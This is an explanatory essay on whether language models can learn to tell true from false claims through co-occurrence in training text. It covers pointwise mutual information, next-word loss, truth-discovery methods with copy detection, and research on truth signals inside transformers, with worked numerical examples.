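# Can a language model learn to reject false claims from co-occurrence patterns in its training text?

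## What it means to judge a claim by what it appears with

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and produces a probability for every word that could come next. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. People wrote that text for many purposes, and some of it is false. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The CDC, the US public health agency, states that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while the website InfoWars states that DNA contaminants in the shots can trigger cancer. Both statements can end up in the same corpus, with neither labeled as true or false.

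Suppose a corpus contains the sentences "the capital of Australia is Canberra" and "the capital of Australia is Sydney". Canberra is the capital, and people probably confuse the two because Sydney is the largest city. Someone who wants a model to reject the Sydney claim could pay annotators to mark it as false, but nobody can do that for every claim on the web. The alternative is to use co-occurrence, which is information already in the text about which words, claims and sources appear together, and how often they do so compared with chance. A claim here is a statement that can be true or false, whatever words express it, so "Sydney is Australia's capital" is the same claim as "the capital of Australia is Sydney".

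### Words, claims and sources

The word "co-occurrence" covers several different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The easiest kind of co-occurrence to count is between words, such as "Sydney" and "Australia" appearing in the same documents. These counts carry factual information. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted shared documents in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte corpus, and used the counts to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". When all the candidate answers were of the right type, picking the one that shared the most documents with the subject gave the right answer about 60% of the time. That matched GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same corpus. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compared several measures of popularity as predictors of whether a model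 answers correctly. On questions about films and songs, the best predictor was how often the subject of the question and the right answer appear together, with partial correlations of up to 0.39 (a moderate association, after allowing for the other measures). On questions about basketball players' birthplaces, a different measure did better for two of the models, possibly because players and birthplaces share too few documents.

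Counts of how often words appear together don't show how the words are related. When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents. Nokia, the right answer in the test, appears with it in 1,744. Kang and Choi found that in 38% of GPT-J's failures, the model ranked a word with a higher count above the right answer. Among the facts whose subject and answer appeared together least, the share was 95%. Some of that rise is arithmetic, because when the right answer has a low count, many more words have higher counts, and a wrong guess is more likely to be one of them. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is small by present standards, but Kang and Choi found the same link between counts and accuracy in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more accurate overall.

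Claims can also appear with other claims in one document. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax may well also call the Earth flat. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the more general truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear with true ones and false with false. They checked it on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, both mentions would carry the label in 0.044% of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This is weaker support than it looks, because labels of this type normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "The minister did not resign" mentions an event that did not happen, yet the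 sentence may be true. The result may therefore partly reflect clustering of negated events rather than of false claims.

If the hypothesis holds, the other claims that appear with a claim give some indication of how far to trust the document containing it. But when two groups of claims rarely appear together, that pattern is the same whichever group is true, so a model needs other evidence to tell which one is.

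Co-occurrence can also mean that many sources, such as websites, authors or documents, state the same claim. Counting those sources is closest to how a careful person checks a fact. It gives different numbers from a word count, because a website that repeats the Sydney claim on a thousand pages adds a thousand to the word count but only one to the count of websites.

### Pointwise mutual information

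Raw counts favour whatever is common. "The" appears with "Australia" more often than any city does. The standard correction is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together, and P(a) P(b) is what that probability would be if they were independent. A score of 0 means that they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each further point doubles the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a) P(b). *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed a version of this score for measuring word association, partly as a tool for dictionary makers. In its 15 million words of news text, "doctors" appeared near "a" 41 times and near "nurses" only 30 times, but the first pair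 scored 0.95 and the second 10.7, because the score corrects for how common "a" is.

It does not do the job for capitals. Take an invented corpus of a million documents, of which 20,000 mention Australia:

| Name | Documents with the name | Of these, with "Australia" | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 8,000 | 6,000 | 160 | 5.23 |
| Canberra | 1,000 | 600 | 20 | 4.91 |
| A fictional town from one short story | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 5.64 |

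For Sydney, P(a, b) is 0.006 and P(a) P(b) is 0.008 × 0.02, or 0.00016. The ratio is 37.5, and its base-2 logarithm is 5.23. For Canberra the ratio is 30. The false pairing scores higher because 75% of the documents with "Sydney" also mention Australia, against 60% of those with "Canberra". That difference could have causes unrelated to which city is the capital, such as local news that rarely names the country. If 800 of the Canberra documents mentioned Australia instead of 600, Canberra would score higher, at 5.32, but again for reasons unrelated to which city is the capital. PMI is also symmetric, so swapping a and b doesn't change the score, even though "is the capital of" runs in only one direction.

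The fictional town scores highest. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* warns that very rare words tend to get very high scores. One remedy it gives is to add a small constant to every count before computing the score. Church and Hanks ignored pairs they had seen five times or fewer.

A more awkward limitation for rejecting claims is that negative scores are hard to establish. A negative score means that two words appear together less often than chance predicts, which is ideally how a false pairing would stand out. But if each word has a probability of one in a million, chance predicts that they appear together once in a million million, and showing that the true rate is even lower takes an enormous corpus. The usual practice is therefore to replace all negative scores with zero, which discards the scores one would have used to reject claims.

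The formula also works when a and b are two claims, or a claim and a source, rather than words. The doubling that Ravfogel and colleagues measured in news articles corresponds to a PMI of about 1.

### Next-word training and its loss

A language model picks up co-occurrence through ordinary training, without anyone having to compute PMI. At each point in the corpus, the model takes in the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training program then looks up the word that came next and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and it grows as the probability gets smaller. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average loss. As the textbook chapter *Large Language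 Models* explains, this needs no human labels, because the correct answer at every step is the next word in the corpus.

In training, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that the words "the capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "Canberra" 70 times and by "Sydney" 30 times, and that nothing else in the text helps to predict which. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 (using base-2 logarithms). A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 is much closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss is 2.0 because it gives such a low probability to "Sydney" in the 30 sentences where that word occurs. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.7 and 0.3. If the counts were reversed, it would push the model towards favouring Sydney. Joshi and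 colleagues call this the classic view of language models, on which a model is more likely to produce the most frequent statement whether or not it is true.

In a real corpus, though, the text around the 30 false sentences may differ from the text around the 70 true ones. The false sentences may appear near other mistakes or on a certain sort of website. A model that picks up the difference can lower its loss by predicting "Canberra" in one setting and "Sydney" in another. To that extent, information about which text is reliable helps a model predict the next word. But the model won't necessarily favour the reliable text when it answers a question.

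### What counts as rejecting a claim

"Reject" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, a model rejects a false claim if it gives that claim less probability than the true alternative. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, measure this with a "comparison ratio", such as the probability of "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" divided by the probability of "London" in the same place. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 as the capital of Australia rejects the Sydney claim in this sense, but it would still produce the claim 30% of the time if it sampled answers from those probabilities.

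Requiring the model to call the claim false when asked about it is a stricter test. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a model can pass the comparison test on word association alone. They invented names for countries and their capitals and assigned each capital a real animal, such as the lion, for which it was supposedly famous, so these facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then fine-tuned several models (trained them further) on sentences stating the facts directly. The comparison ratio was high, but when they added "not" to the sentence, as in "The capital city of France is not", the models gave the city about the same probability as before. One of the models, LLaMA 3 8B, answered every direct question correctly but scored only 58.2% on multiple choice and 38.8% on questions that required combining two facts.

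Other copies of the models were trained on passages that conveyed the same facts indirectly. For example, a passage would give each of three cities a colour and then state the capital's colour, so that all three cities appeared with the country equally often. After this training, LLaMA 3 8B scored 98.8% on multiple choice and 92.5% on the two-fact questions. Strong word co-occurrence therefore seems to hinder learning what a sentence states, at least for new facts in fine-tuning.

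The remaining meaning is that the model learns less during training from text that states the false claim. A developer can do this by multiplying the loss on such text by a number below 1. If the 30 Sydney sentences above counted for a tenth of their normal weight, the probability of Canberra that minimizes the loss would rise from 0.7 to about 0.96. The difficulty is working out which sentences to discount.

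Plausibility, logical consistency and truth are easy to confuse. A claim is plausible to the extent that it fits the patterns of the corpus. A set of claims is logically consistent if all of them can be true at once. A claim is true if it matches the facts. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is plausible but false, and its contradiction with the Canberra claim shows only that at least one of the two is wrong. Experimenters often need a stand-in for truth, and they choose different ones. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts on which most experts in a field agree. In the simplified data that Ravfogel and colleagues use, the "true" answer is the one that is frequent in training for a given subject, so those data cannot show what happens when the frequent answer is false.

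### When agreement is evidence

Of all these patterns, agreement between sources has the most direct claim to be evidence of truth, and it needs two conditions.

Judging a claim by how many sources support it assumes, among other things, that the sources do better than chance. Suppose the capital of Australia is either Canberra or Sydney, both equally likely at the start, and each source independently names the right city with probability 0.6. Each source for Canberra then multiplies the odds of Canberra by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each source for Sydney divides them by 1.5. If ten sources name Canberra and five name Sydney, the odds are 1.5⁵, about 7.6 to 1, which makes Canberra 88% likely. If the sources are right half the time, the same split leaves the odds even. If they are right 40% of the time, Canberra is only 12% likely, so the majority for Canberra is evidence for Sydney.

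When there are more than two candidate answers, "better than chance" has to mean that a source is more likely to state the true answer than any particular false one. Suppose only 30% of sources correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital. If the other 70% are spread evenly over seven other cities, Canberra leads each of them by three to one. But if 60% name Sydney, Sydney leads Canberra by two to one, even though the sources are just as accurate as before. The sources therefore have to be better than chance on the specific question. A source with a good general record can be worse than chance on a popular misconception, which is where we would most like a model to reject false claims.

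The other condition is that the errors are independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one source's mistake should not make another's more likely. Copying breaks this condition, and so do coherent errors, which are false claims that agree because they follow the same story. Suppose that all ten sources for Canberra copied the claim from a single page, while the five for Sydney reached theirs separately. At an accuracy of 0.6, the evidence is then one source against five, and the probability of Canberra drops from 88% to 16%. Next-word training does not correct for copying, so unless developers remove the duplicates beforehand, ten copies of a sentence affect the model's probabilities as much as ten independent reports.

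## Scoring claims by agreement between sources

Nobody knows in advance which websites do better than chance on a given question, or which of them copy from each other. Database researchers have tried to estimate both from the conflicting claims themselves, without labels, a task they call truth discovery. They developed their methods for tables of facts, such as flight times and book authors, rather than for training language models. But the methods score each claim, and a developer could use the scores to give less weight in training to text that states low-scoring claims.

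### Majority vote

The simplest method is to take the answer that the largest number of sources give. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, worked out when this succeeds. Suppose that a question has one true answer and n possible false ones, that each source is wrong with probability e, and that wrong sources spread evenly over the false answers. A source then gives the true answer with probability 1 − e and any particular false answer with probability e/n. The true answer has the advantage if 1 − e is greater than e/n, which rearranges to:

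e < n/(n + 1)

If this holds and the sources are independent, the answer with the most votes is the most likely to be true. If there is only one false answer, sources have to be right more than half the time. With ten, they can be wrong up to 90.9% of the time, because their errors are spread across the false answers and each gets few votes, as in the earlier example of Canberra and seven other cities.

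In real data, though, sources often make the same errors. When Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used a majority vote among online bookshop listings to determine who wrote 100 books, the result was wrong for 29 of them. By far the most common error was a missing author, with 23 cases. Shops that list only the first author or two will give the same wrong answer without copying each other.

A majority vote also treats all sources as equally reliable. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) give the example of a Google search for the height of Mount Everest. The most common figure among the top results was 29,035 feet, but they take Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 feet to be correct.

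### Estimating reliability and truth together

Truth discovery methods alternate between estimating which claims are true and how reliable each source is, because neither is known in advance and each helps estimate the other. They start by treating all sources as equally reliable and score the claims. They then raise the reliability of sources whose claims scored well and lower that of the others. They score the claims again, weighting each source's vote by its new reliability, and repeat until the results stop changing. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) presents TruthFinder, an early method of this kind.

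In the version by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, a vote from a source with accuracy A (the probability that a value it states is true) multiplies that value's score by nA/(1 − A). A value that no source states has a score of 1. The probability that a value is true is its score divided by the total score of all possible values. A source's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it states.

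Suppose the question of Australia's capital has ten possible false answers. A source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the score of its answer by 190, and a source that is right half the time multiplies it by 10. If one 95% source names Canberra and two 50% sources name Sydney, Canberra scores 190 and Sydney scores 100, so Canberra wins even though fewer sources name it.

TruthFinder calculates the probability that a claim is true as the probability that at least one of the sources stating it is right, and ignores the sources that state something else. If five sources name Canberra as Australia's capital and five name Sydney, and each source is right 80% of the time, both claims get a probability above 99.9%. TruthFinder includes a damping factor to reduce this overconfidence.

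The loop relies only on patterns of agreement, which are sometimes not enough. A survey by Li and colleagues illustrates truth discovery with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 give Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya and source 2 gives it as Hawaii. According to the survey, truth discovery picks Hawaii because source 2 is more reliable, but the claims in the example don't show that it is. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on three politicians, and each agrees with source 1 on one other. Since their records of agreement are equal, a method needs something else to favour source 2, such as a lucky tie-break on Gandhi's birthplace, where all three sources differ.

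### Detecting copying

Copying is a bigger problem for the loop than for a simple vote, because copiers agree with each other and so raise each other's estimated reliability. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava found that weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a majority vote.

They explain their remedy with five sources that list the employers of five database researchers:

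| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
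| Halevy | Google | Google | U. Washington | U. Washington | U. Washington |

Source 1 gives the correct employer for everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added an error about Stonebraker. A majority vote gets Stonebraker and Bernstein right but gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

Agreement alone doesn't reveal copying, because two accurate sources will also agree. The better clue is a shared error. There is only one way to be right and there are many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources will rarely make the same mistake. To put numbers on this, let c be the probability that a copier takes any given value from the other source instead of finding it independently. With e = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 10, the probabilities for a single item are:

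| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same true value | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| the same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40.2 |
| different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Each shared truth therefore raises the odds of copying slightly, each shared error raises them about fortyfold, and each difference divides them by five. If a is the probability of copying before looking at the data, and the two sources share t true values and f false ones and differ on d items, the formula, written as odds, is:

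odds of dependence = a/(1 − a) × [(1 − e + ce)/(1 − e)]ᵗ × [(cn + e − ce)/e]ᶠ × (1 − c)ᵈ

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. If a is 0.2, the starting odds are 0.25. Sources 3 and 4 share two truths and three errors, so their odds are 0.25 × 1.2² × 40.2³, or about 23,000, and the probability of dependence is almost 1. Sources 1 and 2 share three truths and differ twice, so their odds are 0.25 × 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.017, and the probability is about 0.02.

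The method then reduces a source's vote to 1 − cp, where p is the probability that the source depends on another one already counted. For Halevy, the University of Washington gets one full vote from source 3, about 0.2 from source 4 and 0.04 from source 5 (0.2 × 0.2, because source 5 may depend on either of the others). That makes 1.24 votes, against 1.99 for Google. Each further copy would add a fifth as much as the one before, so the total could never exceed 1.25.

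The ratio for shared errors is large only when there are many false answers to choose from. If everyone who gets a question wrong gives the same wrong answer, n is 1 and the ratio drops from 40.2 to 4.2. A method that assumed ten equally likely wrong answers would then wrongly classify sources that independently share a popular misconception as copiers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava offer extensions that treat common false values as weaker evidence of copying.

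### When the wrong values look true

The formula depends on which shared values are errors, which is what the procedure is meant to determine. Suppose we first take the majority's values as true. Sources 3 and 4 now appear to share five truths and no errors, so their probability of dependence falls from almost 1 to 0.38. Sources 1 and 2 appear to share two errors, over Dewitt and Halevy, so their probability rises to 0.95. The method would then discount the accurate sources as suspected copiers. For Halevy, the University of Washington would get about 2.5 votes and Google about 1.2, so the next round would start from the same wrong values, and later rounds would not change them.

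Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava avoid this by looking for copying from the very first round, before deciding which values are true. In that round, their calculation allows for each shared value being either true or false. This gives sources 1 and 2 a 0.87 probability of dependence, but each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5 has a probability of 0.99. Google therefore beats the University of Washington by 1.30 votes to 1.24, which corrects Halevy's employer, and Dewitt's is corrected in the same way. In the next round, sources 1 and 2 share only values that the method now treats as true, so their probability of dependence falls to 0.18, and Google's lead grows to 1.85 against 1.25. The paper does not give this example's settings, which evidently differ from those used above.

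At this point the method still picks the wrong employer for Carey. Sources 1 and 2 disagree about him, so UC Irvine and AT&T get one vote each and BEA wins with 1.25. Weighting each source's vote by its estimated accuracy corrects this. Because source 1 keeps giving the winning values, its estimated accuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.97 over eleven rounds, and UC Irvine wins from the fourth round onward.

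### Results on bookshop listings

The same authors tested the methods on 24,364 listings of computer science books by 877 online bookshops. They compared the results for 100 randomly chosen books with the author names on the covers:

| Method | Books with the right authors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Weighting by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79 |
| Copy detection, treating sources as equally accurate | 83 |
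| TruthFinder | 83 |
| Copy detection and weighting by accuracy | 87 |
| The same, with similar author lists supporting each other | 89 |

The gap between majority voting and the best method is large, but some of the other gaps between methods are four books or fewer. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) used synthetic data to show that checking only a small part of the answers can bias comparisons between truth discovery methods. A further check of the 143 books where copy detection with accuracy weighting disagreed with the majority vote is more convincing. When the researchers looked up who wrote these books, copy detection with accuracy weighting was right on 119 and the majority vote on 15.

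In these data, how often a bookshop seemed to be copied was a poor guide to its accuracy. The ten shops that seemed to have the most copiers listed an average of 460 books each, compared with 28 across all shops, but a majority vote among those ten was right only 58% of the time.

The researchers also simulated deliberate falsification, a simple version of the organised repetition that a later section covers. With copy detection, 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another could not overturn a single true value against 25 ordinary sources. But six were enough if they copied only half of their values and chose the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when the source they copied from was right about everything else.

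### From tables to a training corpus

The bookshop listings came as a table, with one row per listing and a column for the authors. A training corpus is running text, so a program has to find the claims before it can count which sources agree. It also has to recognize when two claims are the same. Li and colleagues point out that "29,029 feet" and "8848 meters" are the same height, and that "John Smith" and "Smith, John" may be the same person.

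The largest attempt to do this for the web was Google's *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), which ran 16 extraction programs over more than two billion web pages. The programs produced 2.8 billion triples, which are claims made up of a subject, a property and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The researchers then used the loop described above to estimate how accurate each website was.

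Most of the errors came from the extraction programs rather than the websites. In an example in the paper, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality process the eight pages and together report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. A method that treated every report as an accurate record of what a page said would produce a tie and attribute some of the programs' mistakes to the pages. Knowledge-Based Trust therefore estimates whether a page states a triple separately from whether the triple is true.

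The researchers checked 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because the extracted facts were trivial, such as that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi, and none failed because its facts were wrong. The scores were nearly unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score.

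Knowledge-Based Trust worked much better when it used outside information as well as agreement. Setting the starting accuracies of websites by comparing their triples with Freebase, a public database of facts, raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.44 to 0.69. This area measures how well the scores rank true triples above false ones, and 1 is perfect. Freebase also supplied many of the labels for this test, which may inflate the second figure. Still, outside information is the obvious way to stop the loop from settling on a popular error.

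Knowledge-Based Trust doesn't look for copying, because nobody had managed to scale copy detection to billions of sources. The 877 bookshops form about 385,000 pairs to compare, while the 26 million websites in Google's data form more than 300 trillion. Most pages would also offer little to compare, since 74% of them yielded fewer than five triples.

Developers of language models usually use deduplication, which takes less computation. They remove documents that are identical to another document in the corpus or share most of their text with one. This handles ten websites that post the same page, but not ten that each rewrite it in their own words. "Sydney, Australia's capital, will host the summit" and "the summit will take place in the Australian capital, Sydney" have no long run of words in common, so a program that compares wording will keep both. The bookshop data give some idea of how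 much copying can remain. After removing duplicates, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava found that 508 of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common still looked dependent.

Copy detection based on shared errors could in principle catch the rewritten pages, because both sentences about the summit reduce to the same triple. But it needs enough claims from each source to find a pattern, and errors by the extraction programs can make two unrelated pages appear to share a mistake.

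### Truth discovery with language models

Language models can now do some of the matching that older methods required people to program by hand. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini conflicting values from several sources and asked it for the correct ones. With the best prompts, it beat four older methods, including majority voting, on data about books, films and flights. It isn't clear how much of this came from weighing the sources, because the model may have reproduced answers about the books and films from its training text. On the books, prompts that named the subject matter did much better than prompts with generic labels such as "entity" and "value". This could be because they helped the model retrieve those answers or because they made the task clearer.

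Asking a model to judge the sources has so far improved results little. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how language models handle conflicting documents and treats all documents as equally credible. In a preliminary experiment, a model first rated the documents' trustworthiness. gpt-oss-20b's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

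The most direct recent test of truth discovery treats language models as the sources. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, collected answers to multiple-choice questions from 13 agents, each of which is a language model with a particular prompt or set-up. The agents used only five underlying models. Six of them ran on Llama 3.2 and were right on 43% to 49% of the questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Four ran on versions of Qwen2.5 and were right on 76% to 83%. The table shows how often each method picked the right answer on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of school science questions:

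| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| TruthFinder | 52.5% | 55.4% | 85.8% |
| Copy detection (2009) | 57.0% | 55.6% | 86.6% |
| Copy detection and accuracy (2009) | 53.0% | 56.2% | 85.0% |
| About one vote per underlying model | 71.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen with labelled questions | 82.3% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the older methods scored below a majority vote, including the two that Berti-Equille helped design in 2009. The samples were small, and the differences were not statistically significant for the three older methods in the table. They were significant for some others, including Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates how often each source errs. Dawid–Skene gave the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of the MMLU questions, and that answer was right only 47%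 of the time. It beat a majority vote on simulated agents that made independent errors, so it probably did worse on the real agents because their errors were not independent.

Berti-Equille's own method avoids the circularity by discounting agents that share an underlying model or agree unusually often, without having to identify which answers are wrong. In one test on the ARC questions, she added a growing group of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy stayed at about 86% when she discounted agents by underlying model, but was only about 46% when she discounted them by shared errors, because once the group became the majority, its wrong answers looked true.

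But a group of agents that agree may also be right. Berti-Equille tried hundreds of smaller sets of agents and found that discounting helped on MMLU in 98% of the random sets where the largest group was not the most accurate, but did worse than a majority vote in 84% of those where it was. Neither of the two statistics she tested could reliably distinguish these cases without labels. A few labels helped more than any of the methods. Picking the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions gave 80.5% on MMLU, against 71.1% for the discounted vote.

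## What next-word training learns from claims that appear together

Truth discovery needs a separate program to find the claims in a text and compare the sources. Next-word training has no such step, but it does reward a model for learning which text is reliable. If the truth co-occurrence hypothesis is right that false claims tend to appear together, the earlier claims on a page are one clue to whether later ones are true. When "the Earth is" follows a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can lower its average loss by giving "flat" a higher probability.

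### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated the gain for an artificial corpus. Each example consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "Australia, Canberra, France, Paris". Every subject has one true attribute. With probability ρ an example is true, and both subjects appear with their true attributes. Otherwise the example is false, and both attributes are random draws from the full list. True and false examples don't differ in style or source.

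Now consider a model that has memorized the true attributes and has to predict the last word of an example. If it ignores the first claim, the best it can do is to give the true attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly over the list. If it uses the first claim to work out whether the example is true, it can do better in both cases. In a true example, it can raise the probability of the true attribute from ρ to 1, which reduces the loss by log₂(1/ρ) bits. In a false example, it can stop reserving a probability of ρ for the true attribute and spread that over the list as well. This multiplies the probability of almost any attribute that might come next by 1/(1 − ρ), and reduces the loss by log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits. Since a share ρ of the examples are true, the average saving is:

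ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This is the binary entropy of ρ, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. The formula is exact only for an infinitely long list of attributes, but it is close for shorter ones. With 512 attributes and half the examples true, the saving is 0.99 bits, compared with the formula's 1 bit.

| Share of true examples (ρ) | Bits saved on a true example | Bits saved on a false example | Average |
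|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 | 9.97 | 0.011 |

When most examples are true, the average reduction in loss is small, and most of it comes from the false examples (about four-fifths at ρ = 0.99). In those examples, the model lowers its loss by giving the true attribute less probability. So next-word training rewards a model for recognizing false text, but also for continuing it with more false claims. A model that has learned this may reject a false claim that appears among true ones, but it may also reject a true claim that appears among false ones.

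### How a small model detects a false claim

Ravfogel and colleagues examined the inner workings of a very small, one-layer transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. A transformer represents each position in the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information from earlier words to it. After training, a claim's subject adds its true attribute to the vector, and the stated attribute subtracts itself. After "Australia, Canberra", the recalled Canberra and the stated Canberra cancel out. After "Australia, Paris", Canberra remains as a positive entry and Paris as a negative one. The same happens with the subjects, so Australia and France also remain. A false claim therefore leaves a longer vector than a true one, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

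A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and compares it with a threshold, can't use this difference directly. Suppose it scored "Australia, Canberra" and "France, Paris" above the threshold, and "Australia, Paris" and "France, Canberra" below it. Each vector is the sum of a part for the subject and a part for the attribute, so the two true claims together contain the same parts as the two false ones, and the two pairs must have the same total score. But two scores above a threshold always add up to more than two scores below it.

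Normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length, makes the difference detectable. Every vector in the model also has an entry of 1 that marks its position in the sequence. If all the learned weights equal 1, the vector has length √2 after a true claim and √3 after a false one. Rescaling both to length 1 makes the position entry 0.71 after a true claim and 0.58 after a false one, so a threshold of 0.64 on that entry separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the general case. They also show that normalization makes the model more confident about the next subject's attribute after a true claim. After a false claim, the true attributes of both subjects get the same score, so the model is less confident about which to predict.

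### Facts first, truth later

The model must memorize the true attribute before it can compare a stated attribute with it, and in experiments the two abilities appear in that order. Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer model on a corpus with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, in which 99% of the examples were true. The model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples. At that point it gave the true attribute a probability near 1 even in false examples, so it was not yet using the first claim. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to distinguish true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the probability the model gave the true attribute in false examples began to fall.

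A higher share of true examples delayed this second phase, which still occurred when 99.9% of examples were true but never when all of them were. With only true examples, looking back at the first claim doesn't improve the model's predictions, and training pushes it to attend only to the current subject. A version with its attention fixed to include the first claim did develop the truth signal from true examples alone. These results suggest that ordinary models may need some false text in the corpus to learn to recognize false text.

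The researchers repeated the experiment with natural sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements about topics such as people's birthplaces and languages. They made false statements by swapping in another answer of the same type, then joined statements in pairs that were either both true or both false. Small transformers with two, five or nine layers again memorized the facts first and later separated true from false, almost perfectly by the end of training. But each model was trained on only one type of fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether a signal learned from facts about workplaces would carry over to birthplaces.

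All of these corpora have the clustering built in, so they show that a model can exploit it, but not that models trained on real text do so. To test that, Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, complete sentences about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. They then computed the difference between the model's average activations for true and for false statements, and added a multiple of it to one of the model's layers. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences, which suggests that the direction between the two averages affects what the model writes.

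The drop after false sentences fits the hypothesis, but there may be a simpler explanation. All the sentences were about languages, so the model may only have picked up a pattern of naming the wrong language from the prompt. False sentences about an unrelated subject would better test whether the model had come to treat the text as less reliable in general.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, that its developers had saved during training. Each prompt contained four factual statements, with the earlier ones either all true or all false. The probe score in the table is the chance that the probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last column shows how much more uncertain the model was about the next word after a false context:

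| Training step | Right word ranked first | Probe score | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Pythia learns in roughly the same order as the small models, but its truth signal grows gradually and starts while the model is still memorizing. The researchers suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout its training. The separation in Pythia builds up over many layers, and they found no sign that normalization creates it. The cancellation described above is therefore one way a network can represent truth, and larger models probably use others.

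### Do false claims cluster in real text?

The hypothesis also depends on real text having this clustering. As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues offer only the measurement described earlier, in which two event mentions from the same document both had the label "certain-false" about twice as often as chance predicts.

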